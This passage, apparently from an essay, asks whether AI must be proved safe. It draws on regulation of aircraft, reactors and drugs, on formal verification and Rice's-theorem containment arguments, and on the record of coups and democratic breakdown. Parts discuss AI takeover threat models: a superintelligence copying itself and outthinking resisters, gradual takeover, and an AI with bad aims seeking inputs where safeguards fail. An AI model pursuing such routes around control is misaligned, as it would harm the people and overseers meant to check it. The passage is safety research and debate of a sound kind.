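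The method also depends on correct assumptions about people. Boeing gave its 737 MAX a flight-control function that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing rated a false activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to improve how manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA carried out that instruction in the 2024 circular.

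### Reactors and "reasonably practicable"

British nuclear inspectors use two numbers for each kind of risk. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's Safety Assessment Principles, a new plant should at least meet the higher number, called the basic safety level. If it also meets the lower number, the basic safety objective, inspectors need not press for further safety improvements.

For the annual risk that accidents at the site will kill any given person outside it, the level is one in 10,000 and the objective is one in a million. For the annual chance of an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people, the level is one in 100,000 and the objective is one in ten million.

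An operator whose risk falls between the two numbers must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and the law requires this even below the lower number. English judges explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The employer may stop only when that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and must show that it is.

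Suppose a plant has a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people, and has 40 years left to run. A device that removes this risk would save 0.04 lives on average. If a life is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £80,000, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a device that costs £500,000. The British rule requires the operator to spend considerably more than the benefit. No law fixes the multiple, but if inspectors thought ten was appropriate, the operator would have to buy the device at any price up to £800,000. It could still refuse to pay £50 million, and the risk would then remain.

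This is stricter than a plain risk ceiling, because an operator that has met the ceiling still has more to do. It is less strict than a standard that allows no route to failure, because cost can justify leaving a known route to disaster open.

Russell's comparison with reactors needs care because "meltdown" can refer to different events. He has given the tolerable risk of a meltdown as one in a million or one in ten million a year. Technically, a meltdown usually means damage to a reactor's core, for which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year. If 400 reactors were exactly at that benchmark, one core would be damaged every 25 years on average. Russell's numbers are closer to the British objective for an accident that kills at least 100 people. Most core damage should kill nobody, because a containment building surrounds the reactor.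 A ceiling on AI risk based on "the meltdown standard" could therefore be a thousand times stricter or looser, depending on the event chosen.

### Drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a new drug's benefits against its risks, so the amount of risk it accepts depends on the disease and the other treatments available.

When the FDA approved clozapine for schizophrenia in 1989, doctors already knew it could kill. In a small proportion of patients it destroys the white blood cells that fight infection. Eight patients in Finland died in 1975, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in several countries. Kane, Honigfeld and colleagues (1988) then tested it on patients whom several other drugs had failed to help. In six weeks 30% of those on clozapine improved, compared with 4% of those on an older drug. The FDA approved it for severely ill patients who hadn't responded to other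 treatment, and required them to have regular blood tests.

Alvir, Lieberman and colleagues (1993) followed 11,555 American patients who took clozapine under this scheme. Seventy-three developed the blood disorder, and two of them died. The FDA stopped making pharmacies check the blood tests in 2025, but clozapine still carries the agency's most prominent type of warning. A regulator who insisted that a drug could never kill anyone would have to take clozapine away from people with no good alternative.

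Regulators also approve drugs whose lethal side effects nobody has discovered yet. Typically a few thousand people have taken a new drug in trials. If it kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that it will kill none of the 3,000 people who take it in a trial. If ten million people later take the drug, it will kill about 1,000 of them.

Small increases in common illnesses are just as hard to detect. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug raises that to 1.2%. A trial with 3,000 people on the drug and 3,000 on a placebo would have about 36 heart attacks in the drug group and 30 in the placebo group. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. Among ten million users, the drug would cause 20,000 extra heart attacks.

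Doctors and companies report side effects after a drug is approved, and the FDA can add warnings or withdraw it. This is close to the iterative approach that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu recommend for AI, but drugs must also pass trials first. Monitoring after approval works only because someone can withdraw the drug after the first deaths, before most of the harm has happened. More testing would catch more side effects, but it would delay the drug for patients who need it.

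### Thalidomide

The best-known example in favor of approval in advance is thalidomide, which doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for nausea around 1960. It affected about 10,000 babies worldwide by the usual estimate, and the FDA counted 17 in the United States. In the 2025 debate that The Cognitive Revolution published, Max Tegmark said American women had received it and that it had caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, a figure that is too high by a factor of thousands.

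The American toll was so low because the FDA did not approve thalidomide at the time. The William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, a medical officer new to the agency, reviewed the application. The law then let a drug go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. After learning that some British patients had developed nerve damage, she asked the company to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to birth defects, and Merrell dropped its application a few months later.

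Some American women did take the drug. Merrell had given more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for what it called investigational use, and other women got the drug abroad. Many of the doctors kept poor records, so 17 may be too low, but nothing suggests a number close to Tegmark's.

The true story supports his general point better than his version does. Kelsey didn't know that thalidomide harmed babies, and she didn't demand proof that it could never harm anyone. The burden of proof was on the company, and its evidence was poor. Congress responded in 1962 by abolishing automatic approval and requiring companies to show that their drugs work.

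Tegmark also says the right response to cases like thalidomide is a clinical trial that counts every side effect. An ordinary trial might have missed thalidomide's harm, because the drug causes its typical malformations during a period of about two weeks early in pregnancy, and a trial shows harm only in the kinds of people who take part.

In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide after all, for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for a bone marrow cancer. The drug was still dangerous to babies, but its benefits for these patients were large enough. Doctors could control the danger by requiring patients to follow strict rules on contraception and pregnancy tests.

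### What judges mean by "safe"

Congress has occasionally passed laws that require zero risk, but American courts have refused to find that requirement in laws that require only safety. The leading case concerned benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, and that it should therefore set the lowest limit industry could achieve.

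In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, said that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and noted that people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show that the existing one left workers with a significant risk. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes to be significant.

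Optimists can use this ruling against anyone who claims that a safe AI must be risk-free. It doesn't help those who want regulators to wait for certainty, because Stevens also wrote that OSHA didn't need anything like scientific certainty and could err on the side of protecting workers too much. In 1987 the agency presented a new risk assessment and adopted the limit of one part per million after all.

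In the benzene case the government had the burden of proof, but a company that wants to run a reactor has to show that the reactor is safe enough to license. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on what that phrase means. The campaign group objected to a rule that let the commission consider costs before ordering safety improvements at existing plants.

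The judges held that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when requiring anything beyond that. They struck down the rule because it did not clearly separate the two. They also said that adequate protection need not, and almost certainly would not, mean zero risk. So a regulator can insist on a minimum level of safety regardless of cost without requiring the elimination of all risk.

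### Evidence before use

Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the 2025 debate, said that the FAA requires a manufacturer to make specific claims about a plane's parts, such as the composition of a turbine, but not to prove that the plane won't crash. He said there are also rules about how companies manage risk internally. Tegmark agreed. He thought the government should set the overall requirement, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and let companies decide how to meet it. For AI, he wanted companies to show that the harms are "small enough to be acceptable". Neither man was describing a standard that requires ruling out every route to failure.

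Tegmark exaggerated how uniform existing practice is. He listed cars among the products whose makers must satisfy independent scientists before selling them. In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet federal standards, and the government tests some models and orders recalls afterwards. So an optimist who opposes licensing for AI can cite cars as a dangerous technology that the United States regulates without a licensing scheme for manufacturers' products.

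The bridge comparison is less useful to that optimist. It is a fair reply to Yampolskiy, who wants 100% safety, and to Hunt, who rejects probabilistic solutions. But bridge designers must do their calculations before the bridge opens, and makers of aircraft, reactors and drugs can't start selling on a promise to fix the next version. A pessimist who asks only that AI companies show in advance that the risk is acceptably low asks for what these industries already do. Their practice is not a precedent for demanding that AI companies close every route to disaster.

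*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines risk management as eliminating a risk or reducing it to an acceptable level. Levy and Perl find that no major framework for regulating AI defines that level in measurable terms. They propose that a public authority set a maximum probability of failure for a stated use, and that statistical tests then check whether a system stays below it.

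Bridge engineers could set such a number because they had data, though less than one might expect. They had broken many beams in laboratories. For traffic, Kulicki and colleagues report that the American code relies on a Canadian survey of 9,250 trucks, because no reliable American figures existed. The code's developers treated the survey as two weeks of traffic and extrapolated to 75 years. That is a long extrapolation, but it only predicts more truck traffic, whereas a safety estimate for AI would have to extrapolate from weak systems to much stronger ones.

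## Can software or an AI system be proved safe?

Software comes closer to a guarantee than bridges, aircraft or drugs do. A program is a mathematical object, so programmers can sometimes prove that it behaves correctly on every possible input. Software with such a proof should be the best candidate for a technology with no route to failure.

### What a proof covers

In formal verification, engineers first write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. They then prove that the program meets the specification when it runs on a mathematical model of the intended machine. A separate program usually checks the proof line by line.

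A specification might require a program to average two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, where 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*, and round the result down. The obvious program adds the numbers and halves the sum. This is provably correct on a model where whole numbers can be any size. But on many real machines the largest ordinary whole number is about 2.1 billion, so the sum of two billion and two billion doesn't fit, and the program can return minus 147 million as their average.

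A better program computes *a* + (*b* − *a*)/2, rounding the fraction down. The difference *b* − *a* is at most *b*, and adding half of it to *a* never gives more than *b*, so every number the program computes fits in the machine. That argument covers every allowed pair, whereas testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take more than 70 years.

The first program failed because the model was wrong. A specification can also be wrong. If the specification required only that the answer lie between *a* and *b*, a program that always answered *a* would satisfy it.

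The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and what other programs may do. According to *seL4*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, a language close to the machine's own code. The developers proved that the C code always does what the specification requires. They later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs.

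seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted, including the hand-written assembler, the code that starts the machine, and hardware "working as the formal model predicts". The rowhammer attack on computer memory, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite against provable safety, violates the hardware assumption, but the proof remains logically valid. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that inappropriate claims about seL4's proofs could have serious consequences in real systems.

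So even seL4 can't meet a standard that allows no route to failure, because the hardware can fail. The proof still completely rules out a large class of errors, which no test of a bridge or a drug can do.

### Bugs in verified software

Researchers have looked for bugs in verified programs to see how useful the proofs are in practice. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, the programs that translate what programmers write into machine code. They built a tool called Csmith that writes random C programs. If a valid program gives different answers when compiled with two different compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

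One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. In earlier versions, Csmith found wrong-code errors in the part that reads the programmer's text, which had no proof. It also found bugs in the middle stages, which rewrite code to make it faster, of every compiler except CompCert. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the study's result that Csmith could not make the development version of early 2011 produce wrong code after about six years of processor time. Random testing alone could never show that no such errors exist, but the proof gives a much better reason to believe there are none in the verified stages.

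In a distributed system, several computers have to stay in agreement even when some of them fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) later found 16 bugs in three verified systems of this kind. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, and others invalidated the verified guarantees.

In a mailing-list discussion of the study, Faria (2017) quoted its finding that the bugs were in the specifications, the tools, and the unverified code that connects each system to its operating system and network. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no errors in the verified protocols, which are the rules the computers use to reach agreement. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, adds that a specification can guarantee too little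 or too much, for example about whether a request runs at most once.

The study also found many protocol bugs in unverified systems. In the same discussion, Jones (2017) objected that this is the wrong comparison, because the developers of a verified system have put a great deal of effort into it. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement about whether machine-checked proofs are practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects.

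Proofs work very well for the part of a system they cover, and the remaining failures occur where that part meets something the proof doesn't cover. A kernel has few such points, and its developers can list them, but an AI that talks to millions of people and acts on the internet has far more.

### Rice's theorem and containment

Some writers argue that mathematics rules out a proof of safety for advanced AI. They start from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Rice's theorem extends this to any yes-or-no question about a program's behaviour, as opposed to the way its code is written. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer the question correctly for all of them.

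In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. A perfect harm checker would take any program and determine whether running it will hurt people. If T is a program that can't hurt anyone but may or may not stop, we can write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful. The new program hurts people only if T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T, which Turing proved impossible, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

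The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A cautious checker could approve programs that come with a valid proof of safety and reject all the rest. It would reject some harmless programs, just as a drug regulator rejects some harmless drugs. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they call a superintelligence containable only if the control strategy also lets it act whenever it is harmless.

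A developer can also write the program and its proof together, as in the averaging example, instead of having to judge an arbitrary program that somebody else wrote.

Particular cases can be much easier than the general problem, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Alfonseca and colleagues note that, among very simple computing machines with only five working states, there were about 40 that nobody had proved would or would not eventually stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the question for every five-state machine, with a proof checked by computer. There is still no general method, and for some six-state machines the question amounts to an unsolved problem in mathematics.

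Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply, saying that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, since the seL4 kernel is written in C, a general-purpose language. For some configurations, seL4's developers have also proved that a program running on the kernel can't change data it has no permission to change. The kernel doesn't have to predict what the program will do, because it blocks the request. This can contain programs nobody has analysed, though it can't stop a person from following bad advice that the program displays.

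The point about the world is stronger, because to prove that an AI's advice will hurt nobody, its developers would need a model of the people who receive it. Such a proof would be very hard, since it requires modelling the world and specifying harm, but Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is impossible.

The theorem applies equally to phones and to superintelligence, so it can't by itself justify rejecting one and accepting the other. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident "for all practical purposes" that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but the argument would need evidence about superintelligence in particular.

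### *The Alignment Trap*

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that checking an AI's safety remains intractable even when the standard allows a small error rate.

Yao makes four assumptions:

- The AI is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers on a large set of inputs.
- Verifiers must guarantee that it causes no catastrophe on any input.
- A higher error rate never means a lower risk of catastrophe.
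- Society tolerates less risk as AI becomes more capable, so the permitted error rate approaches zero.

The first and third are reasonable for powerful neural networks. The second is the no-failure-route standard, which objectors say nobody should demand. The fourth depends on possible damage growing without limit, but an AI that can already kill everyone alive can't kill more people by becoming more capable. Counting future generations would make the damage much higher, though still not necessarily infinite. Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million is very low, but it doesn't keep falling as capability grows.

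The central theorem concerns an AI whose input is a string of *m* yes-or-no values, so there are 2ᵐ possible inputs. For any logical formula with *m* variables, one can build an AI that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The AI is perfectly safe only if the formula is true in every case. Deciding whether a formula is always true is "coNP-complete", and no known method does it quickly for every formula. If the formula is false even once, the AI fails on at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs, so permitting an error rate below 1/2ᵐ makes the problem no easier.

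This is correct, but 1/2ᵐ shrinks quickly as variables are added. Suppose the permitted error rate is one in a billion. With 29 variables, 1/2ᵐ is about 1.9 in a billion, so the theorem applies, but there are only 537 million inputs and an ordinary computer could test them all. With 30 variables, 1/2ᵐ is below one in a billion and the theorem no longer applies. With 1,000 variables, it covers only error rates below about one in 10³⁰¹. The region covered by the theorem therefore gets smaller as systems become more complex, although Yao claims that one in a billion "falls squarely within this intractable region" for sufficiently complex systems.

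Three billion random tests of those larger systems without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in a billion, by the same arithmetic as in the drug trial. Yao reasonably objects that a capable AI with bad aims will search for the rare inputs where safeguards fail. But this objection concerns the worst case over inputs, whereas the theorem's difficulty comes from the worst case over AI systems. The theorem shows that some systems are hard to verify, and a developer may be able to build one that is easier to verify.

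Yao also claims that safe networks have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume among the possible settings of a network's internal numbers. The proof has a gap. Yao treats the safety margin as changing continuously with those numbers, so a network with some margin to spare stays safe when the numbers change slightly. If even one such network exists, the safe ones take up some volume. In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1%. If the safe policies took up no volume, the simulation should have found none.

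Safe systems could still be very rare, but their rarity alone doesn't determine whether training can find them, because training doesn't pick networks at random. Almost no random string of letters is an English sentence, yet people write English sentences all the time because they choose the letters deliberately.

### Building an AI and its proof together

Tegmark and Russell, who both want developers to show that AI is safe, have each co-authored proposals for proving it. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want people to write the specification and an AI to write both the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A separate program would check the proof. This checker can be short (they cite one with 300 lines of code), so people could trust the result without trusting the AI. However intelligent the AI is, it can't prove something false. Special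 hardware would run only programs that have a valid proof.

They want most of the programs they deploy to be ordinary code, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and another AI would translate what it had learned into code. Tegmark (2023) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that he and a colleague had trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its method as code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. People already understood how to add binary numbers, so this is weak evidence that anyone could do the same for a large language model.

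Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They argue that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. But failing to find a proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe, because a proof may exist and be far too long to find. Their better argument is that anyone can recheck a proof, whereas a clever adversary can manipulate other kinds of evidence.

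In the same talk, Tegmark said he wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics", the strictest possible standard. But he proposed a milder law, which would ban AGI without "quantitative safety bounds", just as the law bans drugs whose makers can't say what percentage of patients will have side effects.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Russell and Tegmark, proposes a system with three parts: a world model that describes the AI's effects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The verifier may give an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm can't happen, so "guaranteed safe" can refer to this milder standard.

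A safety proof can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for 10,000 steps has at least a 99% chance of being safe in reality. Over a million steps, this minimum drops to 37%. The model would have to be far more reliable to meet Russell's ceiling for extinction risk.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to early bridges. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. An optimist could answer that engineers also learned from the collapses.

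### Specifying harm

The most serious objection to this programme is that nobody knows how to formally specify "harm" for an AI that acts in the open world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

Developers could specify something easier to measure, but a powerful AI might meet that specification without achieving its purpose. If the specification limited hospital admissions, for example, the AI could comply by persuading sick people to stay at home. The specification that let the averaging program always answer *a* had the same flaw, but nobody can list all the ways a specification for a powerful AI could have it.

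Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the related worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI must be able to make complicated plans that work in the real world before it can threaten humanity, so a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. But an attacker needs to understand only one route that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every such route. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that no person or verifier could check.

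One proposal is to model human behaviour as a range of possible actions and prove that the AI is safe whichever one people choose. This avoids having to predict what people will do. But if the range is wide, almost no AI can be proved safe, because somebody could misuse nearly any useful advice, and if it is narrow, the proof doesn't cover people who behave unexpectedly.

Both groups therefore recommend starting with narrower guarantees. Engineers could try to build computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, or AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. These guarantees are much easier to specify than "do no harm", and would be useful even if nobody ever verified a general-purpose AI.

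How much a guarantee helps depends on what other routes to disaster remain. In the earlier example of 100 independent routes, a perfect guarantee for one route raises the builders' chance of blocking them all only from 36.6% to 37.0%. The guarantee helps far more if that route was much less securely blocked than the others.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, still cites the proposal. Safety cases are structured arguments that developers use to try to show that a system is safe enough. Better AI can speed up the search for proofs, but people still have to agree on what the AI should prove.

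If such a proof is impossible for a superintelligence, optimists would give up the standard, while Yampolskiy would give up the technology. Either conclusion also depends on a judgment about how much unproven risk is acceptable, which no theorem about programs can settle.

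## Do governments meet a worst-case standard?

The objection's first premise covers institutions as well as technologies. A constitution sets out what officials may do, much as a specification sets out what a program must do. But officials also enforce the constitution, so they can stop obeying it, and nobody can prove that they never will.

### Designing for knaves

People who design governments have considered the worst case for centuries. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume accepted the maxim that a constitution's designer should assume every man is a knave who acts only from private interest. The maxim's supporters said that people would otherwise have only their rulers' good will to protect them, which they considered no protection at all. Hume found it odd that a maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact". He argued that people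 behave worse in groups because someone who does wrong for his party can count on its approval, so honour no longer restrains him.

The maxim is a worst-case rule about motives. A designer who follows it divides power so that selfish officials check one another, but doesn't have to reject a government that could still fail. Hume thought the British constitution of his day could fail. The House of Commons controlled taxation, so it could have taken the Crown's powers one by one, and it could "only be confined by itself". He thought Cicero or Tacitus would have predicted that it would seize everything. It hadn't, because most members had more to gain from the Crown, which had many offices to hand out, than from taking its powers. Hume's opponents called this corruption, but he considered some of it necessary.

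Optimists about AI can point out that the Commons didn't take over, even though there was a plausible argument from motives that it would. But the Commons held back because its members' private interests differed from the interest of the whole body. Copies of a single AI might not have private interests that differ from the group's.

James Madison defended the proposed American constitution on similar grounds in 1788 in *Federalist No. 51*, reprinted by the Bill of Rights Institute. He wrote that no government would be necessary if men were angels, but that a government of men must control the governed and then control itself. He considered its dependence on the people the main safeguard, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions", by which he meant dividing power among branches that have reasons to resist one another. He did not claim that these precautions would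 always be enough.

### Coups and breakdowns

Powell and Thyne introduced a dataset of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and still update it. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and they count it as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The latest version provisionally includes an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and Powell and Thyne expect to make substantial revisions soon.

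The data for 1950 to 2024 contain 491 coup attempts. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, 245 of them, almost exactly half, removed the leader. The data cover about 12,000 country-years (one country for one year), so a successful coup happened in about 2% of them. A government that faced a 2% risk every year would have a 36% chance of lasting 50 years without a successful coup. But the risk varies widely between countries. Bolivia has had 23 attempts, while many countries have had none. Some coups remove dictators, so a successful coup doesn't always mean that a good constitution failed.

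The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts more coups, over a longer period and with a broader definition. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026.

Elected leaders can also dismantle a democracy without a coup. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions. It counts a democracy as broken down when the country becomes an autocracy, which may still hold elections but not free and fair ones. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Democracy was in substantial decline in 44 countries. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 have broken down. That share may rise, since V-Dem identified the decline in eight of the other 13 only in the past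 two years.

Constitutions often prevent democratic decline, but they seldom stop it once it has started. In a 2025 policy brief, V-Dem reports that between 1994 and 2023 democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 declines whose outcome was known. More than half of all democracies had no such decline in that period.

Madison's constitution is among the current cases. Nord and colleagues report that their measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. They still class the United States as a democracy because its elections remain largely unaffected. These scores are expert judgements, and one year is a short period. If the scores are right, the auxiliary precautions weakened while the main safeguard, dependence on the voters, held.

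### Always and never

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, because one failure could kill millions of people within hours. A nuclear state wants its weapons always to work when its leader orders their use, and never to go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim often make the other harder to achieve.

Suppose a launch requires several officers to act together. Each would fail to carry out a valid order 2% of the time and join an unauthorised launch 1% of the time. If the officers decide independently, requiring two of them lets 96% of valid orders through and gives an attempted unauthorised launch a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Requiring five cuts that chance to one in ten billion, but lets only 90% of valid orders through. Adding more officers never brings the chance to zero. The officers' decisions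 may also not be independent, since one false alarm could deceive all five.

Accidents and false alarms have both nearly caused disaster. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A weapons-safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he was partly guessing.

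American missile crews work in pairs so that no one officer can launch alone, but the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Codes confirm only that the order came from the president, not that he is sane or has understood the situation. Late in Richard Nixon's presidency, by later accounts, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told commanders to check with him before acting on an unusual order from the White House, though he had no clear legal authority to do so. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee that officers could refuse an illegal order, but that he didn't know exactly what would happen next.

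Hume observed of the British Crown that when one person holds a power, an amount that is too great for one ruler may be too little for another, so no fixed limit suits every ruler. Requiring a second official's consent would reduce the danger from a reckless president, but it would also give an enemy another person to kill or delay.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By the same calculation as in the drug trial, 81 years without an attack are consistent with a risk of about 3.6% a year. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't establish that from the record alone.

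### The inference from governments to AI

Nine states hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and most governments have soldiers who could turn on the population. Nobody has shown that the risk from either is below any agreed limit. People rely on elections, courts, deterrence and the consciences of officers. All of these safeguards have failed somewhere, but people expect that they won't all fail at once. They don't ask for proof that governments won't misuse these powers, and most would be worse off with no government. Optimists can therefore say that anyone who accepts governments with these powers should also accept a powerful AI under imperfect, overlapping checks, or explain why AI is different.

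This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it irrational to live with an unproven power. It is a weaker case for building a new one, because living with existing dangers doesn't oblige anyone to add another. People may also put up with nuclear weapons because they can't opt out, rather than because they find the risk acceptable, and dozens of states have joined a treaty that bans them.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument about descendants. Each generation's children hold different values and eventually have more power than their parents. People from 1,000 years ago would dislike much of what we believe, and we can't control what people will believe 1,000 years from now. Yet we allow future humans to be born without demanding a guarantee that they will share our values or treat us well. Hanson considers advanced AIs another kind of descendant and sees no reason to hold them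 to a standard that children don't have to meet. He has also compared humans in an economy run by machines to retirees. Younger workers could overpower retirees and take their savings, but they don't, partly because the same laws protect everyone's property.

The comparison is a good reply to people who object to AI because the future might hold unfamiliar values, but a weaker one to those who expect AI to kill everyone now alive. We also know a good deal about children before they are born. They will need food and company, they will take years to grow up, and most will become attached to the people who raise them. Every previous generation provides evidence for this, though not a guarantee, and we have no such record for superintelligence. Retirees are further protected because workers expect to grow old and need the same laws.

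### What limits a ruler

Pessimists can reply that governments are easier to survive than a hostile superintelligence would be. One reason is that rulers need other people. Hume, in *On Government*, held that authority can never become "quite entire and uncontroulable". He argued that even a despot who drives his subjects like animals has to persuade his own guards to follow him. If soldiers stop obeying and clerks stop collecting taxes, the ruler has no power left. Rulers also die, and none is much more intelligent than the people who might outwit him.

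These limits help explain why many political failures have been temporary. V-Dem finds that in 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, democracy broke down and then returned, and that on average the reversal came within five years of the decline's start. Many of these recoveries are fragile. Among countries that have gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, nearly nine in ten failed to hold the restored level of democracy for five years. Restoring democracy also doesn't undo the killings committed by the previous regime.

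A ruler's death is also a weaker limit than it seems, because parties and armies can outlive all their current members. Stalin's death in 1953 and Mao's in 1976 led to milder policies, but North Korea's ruling family has stayed in power through the deaths of two leaders.

A superintelligence might face none of these limits. It might run factories and weapons without human help, copy itself, and outthink anyone who resisted. Bengio similarly argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that countries or people keep deals only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. He doubts that such a balance would exist between humans and a superintelligence.

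Advanced AI could also weaken the limits on human rulers. Bengio warns that even if people knew how to control a superintelligence, they would still lack the institutions to prevent its owners from abusing it. A ruler whose soldiers and officials are machines no longer has to persuade people to carry out orders. The optimist's inference relies on checks that have worked because governments need people's cooperation, so the record of past governments is less reassuring about a government that can do without it.

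Nuclear command is an exception to the pessimist's reply. A launch requires the cooperation of only a few people, whom the military has trained to obey quickly. Nobody can reverse the strike, and the leader's death in old age would come too late to limit the damage. So people already live under at least one power to which most of the usual limits don't apply. Some limits remain, since crews can refuse to launch and the enemy can retaliate. A nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, which matters if extinction is a special kind of loss.

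### Gradual takeovers

The pessimist's reply compares rulers with a fully developed superintelligence. Before AI systems reach that level, they may pass through the intermediate stage that Barnett and colleagues illustrate with Microsoft. At that stage, an AI would still need people to run its power stations, and rival companies and governments could still defeat it, so it would face much the same limits as an ambitious ruler.

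But political history also shows that people can watch a gradual takeover and fail to stop it. Leaders who dismantle democracies usually do it step by step, over years and in public, and their opponents are as intelligent as they are. The opponents still lost in 41 of V-Dem's 49 completed cases. V-Dem also finds that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its previous level after a decline that lasted more than ten years. An optimist who relies on the intermediate stage therefore needs a reason to think that people will use it to act before the AI, or whoever controls it, is strong enough to stop them.

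## What happened where zero or near-zero risk was required?

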